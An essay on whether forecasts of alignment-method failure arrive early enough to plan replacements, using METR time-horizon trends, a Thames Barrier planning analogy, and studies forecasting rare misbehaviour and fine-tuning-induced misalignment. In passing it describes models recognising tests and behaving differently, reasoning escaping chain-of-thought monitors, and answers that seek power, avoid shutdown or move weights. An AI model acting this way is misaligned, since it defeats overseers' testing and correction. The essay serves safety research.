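# Whether forecasts of alignment-method failure come early enough to change research plans

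## What it means for an alignment method to fail, and how much warning is enough

An alignment method is a technique for making an AI system act as its developers intend, or for checking that it does. Researchers can test a method only on existing models. Some methods rely on an assumption that holds for those models but may not hold for more capable ones, so a method that works this year can stop working on later models even if nobody changes it.

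An alignment method fails when it stops working on current models, or when nobody can show any longer that it works. A developer who saw the failure coming early enough could prepare a substitute. Lead time is the time between a forecast credible enough to act on and the failure it predicts. Replacement time is how long an organisation needs to decide on a new method, develop it, validate it and adopt it. Forecasts can usefully change research plans when lead time is longer than replacement time. In 2023, OpenAI named gaining such lead time as an aim.

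### Three methods and what they assume

The most familiar alignment method is training on human judgements. People read two answers to the same request and pick the one they think is better. A second model learns to predict their choices, and training adjusts the main model towards answers that the second model scores highly. This assumes that people can tell a good answer from one that merely looks good, which is reasonable for a letter or a short piece of code. But a reviewer faced with fifty thousand lines of code, or a plan for a year of research, may well prefer the more convincing of two flawed answers, and training will then reinforce the features that made it convincing.

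Developers also test behaviour before release by putting the model through prepared scenarios, such as requests for dangerous information or a simulated office in which it could hide a mistake, and counting how often it misbehaves. The count matters only if the model behaves the same way in real use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, makes this less certain. A model that has learned that systems under test behave well may change its behaviour when it recognises a test, even if it has no plan to deceive.

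A third method is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts. A person, or more often another model, scans the text for signs of cheating or deception. This assumes that the model has to write out its reasoning to do hard tasks, and that the text is readable and reflects what drives its actions. A more capable model might do more of its reasoning without writing it down, or write in a shorthand that nobody can follow. Researchers warned in 2025 of a possible decline in monitorability, which is how well an overseer can tell what a model is doing from its actions, outputs and reasoning text.

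Each assumption implies a failure threshold, the level of a capability at which the method is expected to fail. For human judgements, that capability is roughly the size and difficulty of the work the model produces, and for release testing it is the model's skill at telling a test from real use. In the meantime, researchers can track a precursor, something measurable in today's models whose growth they think leads to a method failure. For chain-of-thought reading, one precursor would be the share of hard problems that a model solves with no written reasoning.

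Some methods have no such threshold. A proof-checking program examines each step of a mathematical proof against fixed rules, so its verdict is equally reliable whether a student or a superhuman system wrote the proof. Proof checking is therefore capability-robust, meaning that its justification does not depend on the model staying below a failure threshold. Developers still use less robust methods because few of the things they want to check about a model's conduct take the form of a proof.

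### How methods fail

The most obvious failure is that the method stops working. If reviewers reward persuasive errors, for example, the model learns to produce them, and training meant to improve its behaviour makes it worse.

A method can also keep working while nobody can show that it does. A well-behaved model that recognises most of its tests might behave just as well after release, but its test results no longer count as evidence of this, because a badly behaved model with the same awareness could have produced them. For anyone who has to justify a release, losing this evidence is nearly as serious as the method breaking, and it may happen first. If the method later breaks, developers will not be able to detect it from the tests.

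A method that would work if applied can still fail in practice by becoming too slow or expensive to apply. The usual measure here is a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Suppose that a reviewer needs a tenth of the task's length to judge the result, and that training needs 10,000 judgements. At a time horizon of one hour, the reviewing takes 1,000 hours, around half a year of one person's work. At a horizon of a working month, or 160 hours, it takes 160,000 hours, close to ninety person-years. Even if every assumption about the model's honesty still holds, the developer cannot pay for the method at that scale. The developer will probably sample less, check less carefully or hand the judging to another model, which is a different method with its own assumptions.

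The earliest of these dates is the one that matters for planning. A forecast that correctly dates outright breakdown will still mislead a developer who runs out of evidence that the method works, or of money to use it, two years earlier.

### The lead-time condition

Call the date of the failure F, and the date on which a forecast of it becomes credible enough to act on C. Replacing the method takes four stretches of time: D to decide, B to build the new method, V to validate it and A to adopt it. The warning is long enough if

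F − C > D + B + V + A

The left side is the lead time and the right side is the replacement time. Rearranging the terms shows that an organisation must make the decision by F − (B + V + A). Deliberation also takes time, D, so the forecast has to be credible by F − (D + B + V + A).

For example, suppose that in January 2027 credible evidence points to a failure in January 2030, and that a laboratory would need three months to decide, twelve to develop a replacement, six to validate it and three to adopt it. The replacement time is 24 months, so the forecast has to be credible by January 2028 and the laboratory has to decide by April 2028. The forecast was credible in January 2027, which leaves twelve months to spare.

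The failure date in such a forecast usually comes from a growth rate. Doubling time is the time a measured capability, such as the time horizon, takes to double. If a method will fail at a time horizon 64 times today's (from two working days, for instance, to about half a working year), six doublings remain. In general

time to failure = doubling time × log₂(failure threshold ÷ current level)

The example's doubling time of six months puts the failure 36 months away. A doubling time of four months would put it 24 months away and leave no margin.

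Even an early forecast may not leave enough time for validation. Engineers can test a scale model of a flood gate in a tank years before the water rises, but alignment researchers may need an AI model close to the failure threshold before a trial of the new method means much, and no such model may exist yet. If the first suitable model arrives on date M, validation cannot begin before then, so F − M must also exceed V + A. If it doesn't, even a ten-year warning won't help, except perhaps by giving researchers time to prepare candidate methods. A developer can push F later by holding a new model back from use while it tests the replacement method on it, but competitors may not delay their own models.

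Neither side of the condition is known exactly, so the useful version of it is a statement of probability:

P(F − C > D + B + V + A) ≥ 1 − ε

Here ε is the risk of a period with no working method, and the developer has to choose its value. Suppose in the same example that the 36 months of lead time have a standard deviation of 12 months, the 24 months of replacement time have one of 9, and the two are independent and normally distributed. The margin then averages 12 months with a standard deviation of 15 (the square root of 12² + 9²), and the chance that it is positive is about 79%. This leaves roughly a one in five chance of a gap, even with an average margin of a full year. Reducing that chance to 5% would require an average margin of about 25 months, which means a credible forecast about four years before the expected failure instead of three.

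Those assumptions are generous. Research projects overrun more often than they finish early, which skews the replacement time towards long delays. Failure time and replacement time are also probably not independent. If AI systems speed up research in general, early failures will tend to go with quick replacements, which improves the odds. But the odds get worse if fast progress pulls staff and computing power away from safety work and into building models, because early failures will then coincide with slow replacements. It is hard to say in advance which effect will be larger. The spread around F also normally widens the further ahead one looks, so the forecasts that leave the most time deserve the least confidence.

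### When the clock starts

A worry about an alignment method becomes useful for planning when it specifies the method, a capability and a rough date, with enough evidence that the people who control budgets and staff would be wrong to ignore it. Lead time is best counted from that point. Counting from the day someone first raised the problem would give almost every method failure years of warning, since somebody has worried in print about nearly every way an alignment method could go wrong. Many of those worries have not come true, or not yet, and a laboratory that had funded a replacement method in response to each one would have had little money left for anything else.

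How much evidence is enough depends on what the forecast would have them do. In the simplest case, acting now is worthwhile if

p × L > K

where p is the probability that without action there will be a period with no working method, L is the loss that such a period would cause and K is the cost of acting. If the loss is twenty times the cost, a probability above 5% will do. It follows that one forecast can be credible enough for a cheap step, such as measuring a precursor every quarter, and still fall well short of what would justify moving half a research team. An organisation can therefore start the cheap, slow parts of a replacement before it commits to the expensive ones, and shorten the replacement time that remains.

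A threshold test, unlike a forecast, shows that a capability has already reached a certain level. If that level is the failure threshold itself, the lead time is zero on the day of the result. Developers can set the test at a lower level so that it triggers earlier, but they need a growth rate to estimate how much time remains, and a test result combined with a growth rate is a forecast. By the time an incident causes harm, the method has already failed. The lead time is then negative, because the old method is not working during the whole time it takes to replace it.

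Incidents do have the advantage of persuading people. London has the Thames Barrier, a line of movable gates that closes the river against storm tides, because of the North Sea flood of 1953. According to the University of Southampton's *Earliest detection of sea level rise accelerations*, planning started soon after the flood, and the Barrier came into operation in 1982. For nearly thirty years, the city depended on old defences that everyone concerned knew were inadequate.

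### The same condition in flood planning

Climate planners already have terms for lead times of this kind. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) builds its method around the adaptation tipping point, the conditions under which an action no longer meets its stated objectives. A dike that holds up to a metre of sea level rise has its tipping point at one metre. The date when the sea reaches that level depends on the climate scenario, and the paper calls it the action's "sell-by date". The tipping point and the sell-by date correspond closely to a failure threshold and a failure date. They should be kept apart because an engineer can be sure how much sea level rise a dike can withstand but very unsure when that rise will happen.

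To find the sell-by dates, planners run each action through a large set of simulated futures and look at the range of years in which it stops being adequate. They then map which actions could follow which, choose signposts to monitor, and set a trigger value for each signpost at which the next action begins. Haasnoot and colleagues accept dates that are "roughly right", such as a tipping point expected in 50 years, in 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest. That is precise enough when a replacement takes twenty or thirty years, since even the earliest date leaves time to build it, but not when the earliest plausible date falls inside the replacement time. They tested their method on paper, on water management in the Rhine delta, and present the exercise only as initial evidence for it.

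The Environment Agency, the public body responsible for flood defence in England, began work in 2002 on Thames Estuary 2100, a plan to protect London from tidal flooding until the end of the century. The project's engineers described its logic in *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (2008). Each intervention has a lead time and a decision point set early enough to allow for uncertainty, and significant changes in the monitored indicators prompt a review of the plan. In the Environment Agency's *TE2100 Plan* (2012), the decision points fall 10, 20 or more years before the works they trigger. The largest decision concerned the Thames Barrier, which had to be replaced or strengthened by 2070. Because construction would take so long, the planners set 2050 as the last date for choosing an option.

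The planners deliberately put off the choice in 2012. Building immediately for the sea levels predicted for the end of the century would have cost a great deal and risked what the Environment Agency called an expensive "white elephant" if the sea rose more slowly. The two options they compared in detail, improving the old Barrier or building a new one, called for the same work until 2070, so they lost little by waiting. They selected ten indicators to watch, from mean sea level to public attitudes, and planned a review at least every ten years.

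The first full review changed several deadlines. A table in the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists the 2012 deadlines beside the current ones.

| Work | Deadline in 2012 | Current deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the Barrier, first stage | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the Barrier, first stage | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose the Barrier's upgrade or replacement | 2050 | 2040 |
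| Have that upgrade or replacement in operation | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise defences upstream of the Barrier, second stage | 2100 | 2090 |

The third and fourth rows show the deadline for the decision moving ten years earlier, even though the expected failure date of the Barrier stayed at 2070. The Environment Agency attributed the change to the time needed for planning and approval before construction can begin. In the terms used above, F stayed the same while the estimate of B + V + A rose from twenty years to thirty. Further downstream, the agency raised the planning time for defence upgrades from five years to between ten and fifteen. The engineers were experienced, and walls and gates have a record going back generations, but the first estimates of replacement time were still too short by a third or more.

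Cheap early steps also belong in the plan. A new barrier would probably stand downstream of the present one, in Long Reach or Gravesend Reach, where land is in high demand. The Environment Agency explains in *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* (last updated December 2025) that it will need the right to the land for every option until it chooses one. Holding sites it will never use costs money, but it shortens the time needed to replace the barrier later.

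In one respect, flood planners have a much easier task than anyone forecasting a method failure, because they know their thresholds. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) explains that when projections of sea level change, the agency moves the dates but not the required heights of the defences. Nobody has a comparable figure for the level of evaluation awareness at which release testing stops being informative. Measuring the sea also doesn't change its level, whereas a model that recognises tests may behave differently during them.

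Even with known thresholds and a tide gauge, the moment of credibility, C, can come late. Sea level varies so much from year to year that a real acceleration is hard to tell from a run of high years, and researchers at the University of Southampton found that detecting one could take from a few years to more than a decade. That whole delay is subtracted from the lead time, because the water is already rising faster before C arrives.

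Some think the agency is leaving itself little time to spare. In e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood*, the hydrologist Hannah Cloke objects to its "wait-and-see attitude" and points out that the present Barrier took 31 years from the flood that prompted it. The agency replies there that it already plans for the higher sea level rise scenario in the official 2018 projections, and that a decision by 2040 leaves enough time for 2070.

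That answer depends on 2070 being right. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported, according to 72news.ru's *Лондон решил досрочно возвести новую дамбу от наводнений*, that the Barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060. The account is second-hand and rests on unnamed officials, so it deserves some caution. If it is correct, and if the thirty years that the Environment Agency now allows between decision and operation are necessary, the deadline for the decision falls between 2020 and 2030. The earlier replacement would be due to wear. The gates have closed more than 220 times since 1983, more often than the designers expected, and heavy use has left crews less time for repairs. The agency's limit is an average of 50 closures a year, which the officials expect the Barrier to reach by 2035. The 2070 date is the agency's estimate of when the Barrier will stop giving the required protection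 against storm tides. The gates may become too worn to close reliably while they are still tall enough for the highest tide.

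## How uncertain the date of failure is

To forecast when an alignment method will fail, researchers have to estimate both how fast the relevant capability is growing and the level of capability at which the method fails. An error in either estimate shifts the forecast date. Researchers have put a lot of work into measuring the growth and much less into finding the level.

### How fast the capability grows

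Most estimates start from the work of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs AI models on the same tasks and fits a curve to each model's results. If t is the time a person needs for a task, the model's estimated chance of success is

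p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where b controls how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve passes 80%.

Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their colleagues at METR introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (207 days on METR's figures for 2019 to 2025), and perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks and found shorter doubling times. The horizon doubled every 131 days for models since 2023, compared with 165 days on the old tasks, and every 89 days for models since 2024. Over a year, the horizon grows by a factor of 3.4 if it doubles every 207 days, 7 if it doubles every 131 days, and 17 if it doubles every 89 days.

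A short window contains few models, so a couple of strong releases near its end can make the trend look steeper, while a long window includes years that may no longer be relevant. The scale may also distort the trend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data without assuming that task difficulty for the models rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly rose. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. Frontier models crossed that easier range in 2023 and 2024. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts GPT-4, from March 2023, at 4 minutes and o1, from December 2024, at 40. Some of the fast growth since 2023 probably comes from this, and there is no reason to expect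 that part to repeat at longer horizons.

The newer data, though, show no slowdown so far. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports METR's next round of measurements, which used much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months (110 days) and reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That doubling time still means tenfold growth a year, the same rate as in early 2026, when the post *METR Time Horizons* predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

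Growth could also speed up if AI systems do more of the research that produces their successors. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic looking for signs of this. They found that the company's scores on its own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* They attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders will find that attribution hard to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the change, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. METR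 is confident, however, that training compute was not the cause.

### Why the newest measurements are the least certain

METR can locate a model's 50% horizon only if the model fails a fair number of tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January 2026 set take a person eight hours or more, and the best models solve some of the hardest. The horizon estimate for these models therefore depends on a handful of tasks, and METR has had to guess the human times for some of them. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a confidence interval from about 5 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or nearly 16 months of growth at 131 days per doubling.

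In May METR reported a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it had evaluated in March. It also added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The November tasks extend the range, but Faisal reports that most of their human completion times are estimates.

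Human times are uncertain for shorter tasks too, and correcting for this can lower or raise the estimated horizons. In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) suggested that noise in the human times might inflate frontier horizons enough to justify cutting them by about 30%, but could not rule out anything from zero to 60%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for failed human attempts, which METR's averages leave out, and found horizons 28–47% longer. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

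This affects a forecast less than one might expect. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, because an error that inflates all horizons by the same factor doesn't change their growth rate. Such an error also cancels out of the date if the forecaster measures the failure threshold on the same scale, because the formula uses only the ratio of the threshold to the current level. An error that grows with task length would not cancel. For example, METR may have used stronger testers on the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

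### A worked date

If the horizon was 16 hours in March 2026 and some alignment method fails at 167 hours, a working month, the horizon must double log₂(167 ÷ 16) = 3.4 times before the method fails. The 167-hour threshold is invented to show how the date depends on the assumptions, and no experiment connects the failure of any alignment method with that horizon. If each doubling takes 89 days, the method fails after 10 months, in January 2027, but if each takes 207 days, it fails after 23 months, in February 2028.

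The table gives the time to failure from March 2026 if the threshold is ten times lower or higher.

| Assumed failure threshold | Doubling every 89 days | Every 131 days | Every 207 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.7 hours | already reached | already reached | already reached |
| 167 hours | 10 months | 15 months | 23 months |
| 1,670 hours | 20 months | 29 months | 46 months |

The choice of doubling time moves the date of failure by 13 months if the threshold is fixed at 167 hours, and the choice of threshold moves it by 29 months if the doubling time is fixed at 131 days. The two would add equal uncertainty to the date if the forecaster could estimate the threshold to within a factor of about three in either direction.

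Treating both ranges as 90% intervals gives a rough estimate of how much research could reduce the uncertainty. The threshold contributes a standard deviation of 8.7 months and the doubling time contributes 3.7, for a combined 9.5 months. Halving the uncertainty about the doubling time would reduce the total only to 8.9 months, while halving the uncertainty about the threshold would reduce it to 5.7. On these assumptions, a laboratory that started in March 2026 and needed 24 months, give or take nine, to replace the method would have had about a one in four chance of finishing in time.

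Acceleration matters mostly for distant thresholds. If the first doubling took 131 days and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, models would reach the 167-hour threshold under two months sooner than at a steady rate, and the 1,670-hour threshold seven months sooner.

With the November measurements, the calculation can start later. If GPT-6 Astra's working week is 40 hours and counting starts from its release in September 2026, 2.1 doublings remain. At 110 days per doubling, the date is April 2027, and doubling times of 89 to 207 days give dates from March to November 2027. The spread due to growth has shrunk from 13 months to eight because less growth is left to forecast, but uncertainty about the threshold has not shrunk. Waiting will therefore make the date more precise only if someone is also finding out where the method fails.

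### Which capability the threshold refers to

Choosing the wrong kind of task can cause a larger error than a tenfold mistake in the threshold. In a January note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) reported that horizons for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. A 40-fold difference is 5.3 doublings, which take nearly two years at 131 days each. If a method's failure depends on that kind of skill, a date calculated from software tasks will be far too early.

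Ordinary research work inside the laboratories also differs greatly from METR's tasks. Naam compared company data with estimates based on METR's chart and found 80% horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The chart-based estimates were 41 and 33 times higher. Part of the gap was to be expected, because METR times people who are new to the material, and someone who knows it well may be up to ten times faster. METR's tasks also have clear success criteria that a program can check.

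Naam concludes that real progress is much slower than the benchmarks imply. The evidence that real capability is lower than the benchmarks imply is stronger than the evidence that it is growing slowly. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, agents succeeded 35% of the time on research tasks of four to eight hours in October 2026, up from 23% on tasks of two to four hours in March. The length of task they could complete about a quarter of the time had more than doubled in seven months. Naam uses an 80% success rate, at which the gap between benchmarks and real work has widened. Both findings can be true if models are improving at long tasks faster than they are becoming reliable on short ones. An alignment method might fail when a model can sometimes do something dangerous, or only when it can do it reliably, and these would happen on different dates.

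Some of the relevant capabilities have no trend line yet. Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that need judgement, such as designing a new AI evaluation. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). There are too few such tasks to predict how fast models will improve on them. But a model's skill at persuading human reviewers to accept flawed work may follow its judgement more closely than its programming ability. Researchers separately track how well models reason without writing out steps.

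Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that the problem affects every measure of AI capability, because none has a unit that always represents the same amount of improvement. If so, a forecaster who extends a straight line on a benchmark can predict when the score will reach some value, but not how much more capable the model will be by then. Some researchers avoid having to convert scores into capability by trying to predict failures directly from the behaviour of earlier models.

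### How well forecasters have done

In March 2025, METR projected that models would be able to complete tasks lasting a working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031, as Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) reported. The formula gives a similar date, May 2029, after 7.4 doublings of 207 days each from about one hour. A year later, the starting point was 16 hours, and even the slowest doubling time gave February 2028, before METR's range begins. Models haven't reached the milestone yet, so the projection could still turn out right, but only if growth falls well below its long-run rate.

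In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the best 50% time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By early March, METR had estimated a 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) she already called her forecast much too conservative. If GPT-6 Astra's estimated horizon of a working week holds up, the best horizon reached her 80th percentile about four months before the end of the year.

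The Forecasting Research Institute found the same tendency in a larger group. In spring 2026, its panel expected the best 80% horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of the year. METR had measured 3.1 hours by 8 May. At any of METR's doubling times, growth from 3.1 to 3.4 hours takes less than a month.

Forecasters have also overestimated progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls reasonably compelling arguments that progress in 2025 would be very fast, perhaps reaching an 8-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, reached about 2 hours 17 minutes on the tasks METR then used. Greenblatt later underestimated progress. According to thezvi's blog post on the Anthropic assessment, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's team had not expected a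 substantial acceleration either.

Forecasts of the level a few months ahead have typically been off by only a doubling or two. Forecasters disagree much more about what will happen further ahead. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, revised its forecasts in November 2026 after METR's work at Anthropic. Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, moved his median for an AI system that could take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027, as quoted in thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. The group's members now give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a median of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, on a similarly demanding definition, provided it arrives this century. The panel answered in spring, before the newest evidence, but that explains little of the gap of more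 than twenty years. Even among people worried about extreme risks from AI, most still expect them in a few years rather than a few months, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

A laboratory that trusted Lifland's forecasts and planned around the median would have lost about three years of expected lead time in one revision. The errors of 2026 have mostly been in this direction, with failure predicted too late. That is worse for planning than predicting it too early, because the laboratory may have no replacement ready when the method fails, rather than one that sits unused for a while.

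### Whether the order of events is enough

If a replacement is ready before models reach the failure threshold, the plan works equally well whether they reach it in 2027 or 2040. The order of events is often easier to judge than their dates, but the growth rate still determines how much time there is to prepare the replacement. Suppose that AI research assistants could build and check the replacement themselves at a horizon of 80 hours, while the old method fails at 167. Models would reach 80 hours first at any growth rate, but the assistants would then have about one doubling in which to do the work. That doubling takes about three months at the fastest rate and seven at the slowest.

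Much of the replacement time also depends on people. To start early enough, a laboratory needs a trigger of the kind that flood planners set:

trigger level = failure threshold ÷ 2^(replacement time ÷ doubling time)

With a threshold of 167 hours and a replacement time of 24 months, the trigger for starting work on a replacement is a horizon of 14.5 hours if the horizon doubles every 207 days, or 34 minutes if it doubles every 89 days. o1 had passed the lower trigger by December 2024, while Opus 4.6 was still just short of the higher one in February 2026. Two laboratories that agree on the order of events could therefore differ by more than a year on when to start.

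A laboratory that expects one method to fail before another can use that order to decide which replacement to build first. But when the methods' failure thresholds are on different scales, the order can depend on how fast each measured quantity grows. For example, the threshold for release testing is a level of evaluation awareness, and the one for human review is a task length.

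## How well failures can be predicted from earlier models

To predict from a capability trend when a method will fail, a forecaster has to know the capability level at which it fails, and hardly anyone has measured that level for any method. Forecasters can sometimes avoid needing this level by measuring the failure itself, or something close to it, in existing models and extrapolating. Since 2024, researchers have tried at least four kinds of extrapolation: over the number of queries, over training data, over the gap between two models, and over training compute. The warning these could give ranges from hours to years.

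### Rare behaviour at deployment scale

Release testing can miss a failure because the test is small. A developer may try a few thousand prompts, while a popular model answers billions a day, so a behaviour that appears once in a million answers will almost certainly not turn up in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimated the risk of such behaviour from tests in which it had not occurred.

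A prompt that gets a harmless answer once may get a harmful one on another try. Jones and colleagues define a prompt's elicitation probability p as the chance that a fresh answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. For most prompts p is close to zero, and much of the risk comes from the few where it is highest. They convert each p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and look only at the top of the range. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used for record floods, gives reasons to expect a simple pattern there: the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in a straight line, as in the tail of a Gumbel distribution. If one prompt in n scores above ψₙ, then

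ln(1/n) = aψₙ + b, so ψₙ = −(ln n + b) / a

and the worst prompt in n has an elicitation probability of about exp(−exp(−ψₙ)). The researchers find a and b by fitting the line to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend it to a larger n.

Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a probability p of 0.1% of eliciting the behaviour, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 1%. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If the trend is a straight line on a log-log plot, −ln p falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The worst prompt in 10,000 should then reach about 5%, and the worst in 100,000 about 13%. Small probabilities also add up. If 10,000 prompts each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of eliciting the behaviour, the chance of seeing it at least once is 63%.

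The first trial was on misuse. The researchers generated prompts asking for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and measured how likely several Claude models were to give a specific harmful answer. They used a sample of 900 prompts to forecast the highest such probability among 90,000 prompts, and their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

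Their second trial is closer to alignment. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set a model up as, say, a sales or medical assistant, and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet questions with two possible answers. In one answer, the model sought power, avoided shutdown or moved its weights elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for a baseline that fitted a log-normal distribution to the whole sample. But most of the method's advantage came from easier cases, in which the small test had already found a system prompt that made the misaligned answer more likely than not. In the remaining cases, where a developer would need the forecast, the average error was 0.14 for the method and 0.18 for the baseline.

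It did much better at forecasting what share of system prompts would make the model give a misaligned answer, where it was off by a factor of about 11 and the baseline by a factor of more than 10,000.

The lead time is short because the forecast concerns a model that already exists. If a model receives a billion queries a day and one in 10,000 is of the relevant kind, 100,000 relevant queries arrive each day. That is about the largest deployment for which Jones and colleagues could check their forecasts of the worst prompt. They expect the trend to hold for much larger volumes, but checking would take millions or billions of queries. For most behaviours, the warning therefore covers only the time between the test and the release, plus perhaps a few days. In that time, a developer can patch the model or add a filter, which is much quicker than replacing an alignment method.

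The forecast also assumes that test prompts and real ones come from the same distribution. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to bring the two closer by simulating ordinary use of a new model, then audited its responses. Their estimates of misbehaviour after release were better than those from adversarially selected production data, particularly for kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency had changed by at least half. The simulation also produced rates of evaluation awareness much closer to those in real traffic than traditional tests did. Public chat data worked as a starting point too, so outside researchers could run such a test without the developer's private logs. But the method still needs the finished model, so it gives no earlier warning.

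### Misbehaviour caused by training data

A developer can get a slightly earlier warning by predicting what training will do before running it. Researchers have studied this most for fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Fine-tuning on data with one narrow flaw, such as bad advice in a single field, can make a model misbehave in unrelated situations. Developers often can't tell from reading the data whether this will happen.

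In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) set up a forecasting contest with more than 5,000 questions. Each question names one of 17 models, one of 32 datasets and one of 16 failure modes, such as sycophancy or deception, and asks for the probability that fine-tuning the model on that dataset will make the failure clearly more common. To determine the answers, the researchers fine-tuned the models and tested them before and after with 200 multiple-choice questions per failure mode. An increase counted only if it was statistically significant and larger than the drift caused by fine-tuning the same model on harmless data.

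The forecaster learned from the 12 weaker models and faced questions about the five strongest, with datasets it had not seen either. It combines four signals in a logistic regression:

- how often the failure mode appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs
- how coherently the new data pushes a model towards that failure, as judged by an AI auditor that reads the dataset
- how strongly the data pushes towards misbehaviour of any kind
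- how often the target model already chooses the misaligned answer

Chen and colleagues report three measures of accuracy. One is the share of correct yes-or-no forecasts on a test set resampled so that the failure appears in half of the cases. Guessing would get 50% of these right, and the four-signal forecaster got 69.7%. Another is AUROC, the chance that the forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the failure appeared than to one where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The four-signal forecaster scored 0.801, while frontier models given only the question and a sample of the data scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

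The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, but that is a weak baseline here because the failure appeared in only about 22% of the test cases. Someone who knew only that rate and always answered 22% would have scored 0.17. The four-signal forecaster scored 0.134, about a fifth lower. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four signals in its prompt, ranked the cases almost as well (0.785), but its Brier score was 0.206, worse than always answering 22%.

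These results may apply less to failures in *stronger* models than the design suggests. The five strongest models in the contest, which include GPT-4.1 from April 2025, are all weaker than the frontier models that served as forecasters. The dataset also explained more of the variation than the model or the failure mode did. A frontier model given the results of weaker models trained on the same data still did worse than the four signals. The contest therefore mainly shows that some data is bad for most models and that a careful reader can often recognise it. It provides less evidence about failures that appear because a model has become more capable.

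Chen and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, on datasets of about 1,000 examples. Developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, and the forecaster is untested on that kind of training. Multiple-choice answers are also an imperfect guide to how a model behaves. When the researchers used the signals to remove suspect examples from a real chat dataset, the four models they fine-tuned on the filtered data gave fewer misaligned answers than without filtering. But in longer simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, filtering reduced the added misalignment from 0.13 to 0.09, a difference within the error bars.

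The warning comes after the developer has chosen the data but before training starts. For a dataset of 1,000 examples, that leaves hours to act. This may be enough, because the remedy is to edit the dataset, which is also quick. The warning would not help a developer whose whole training method had stopped working.

### Oversight of stronger models

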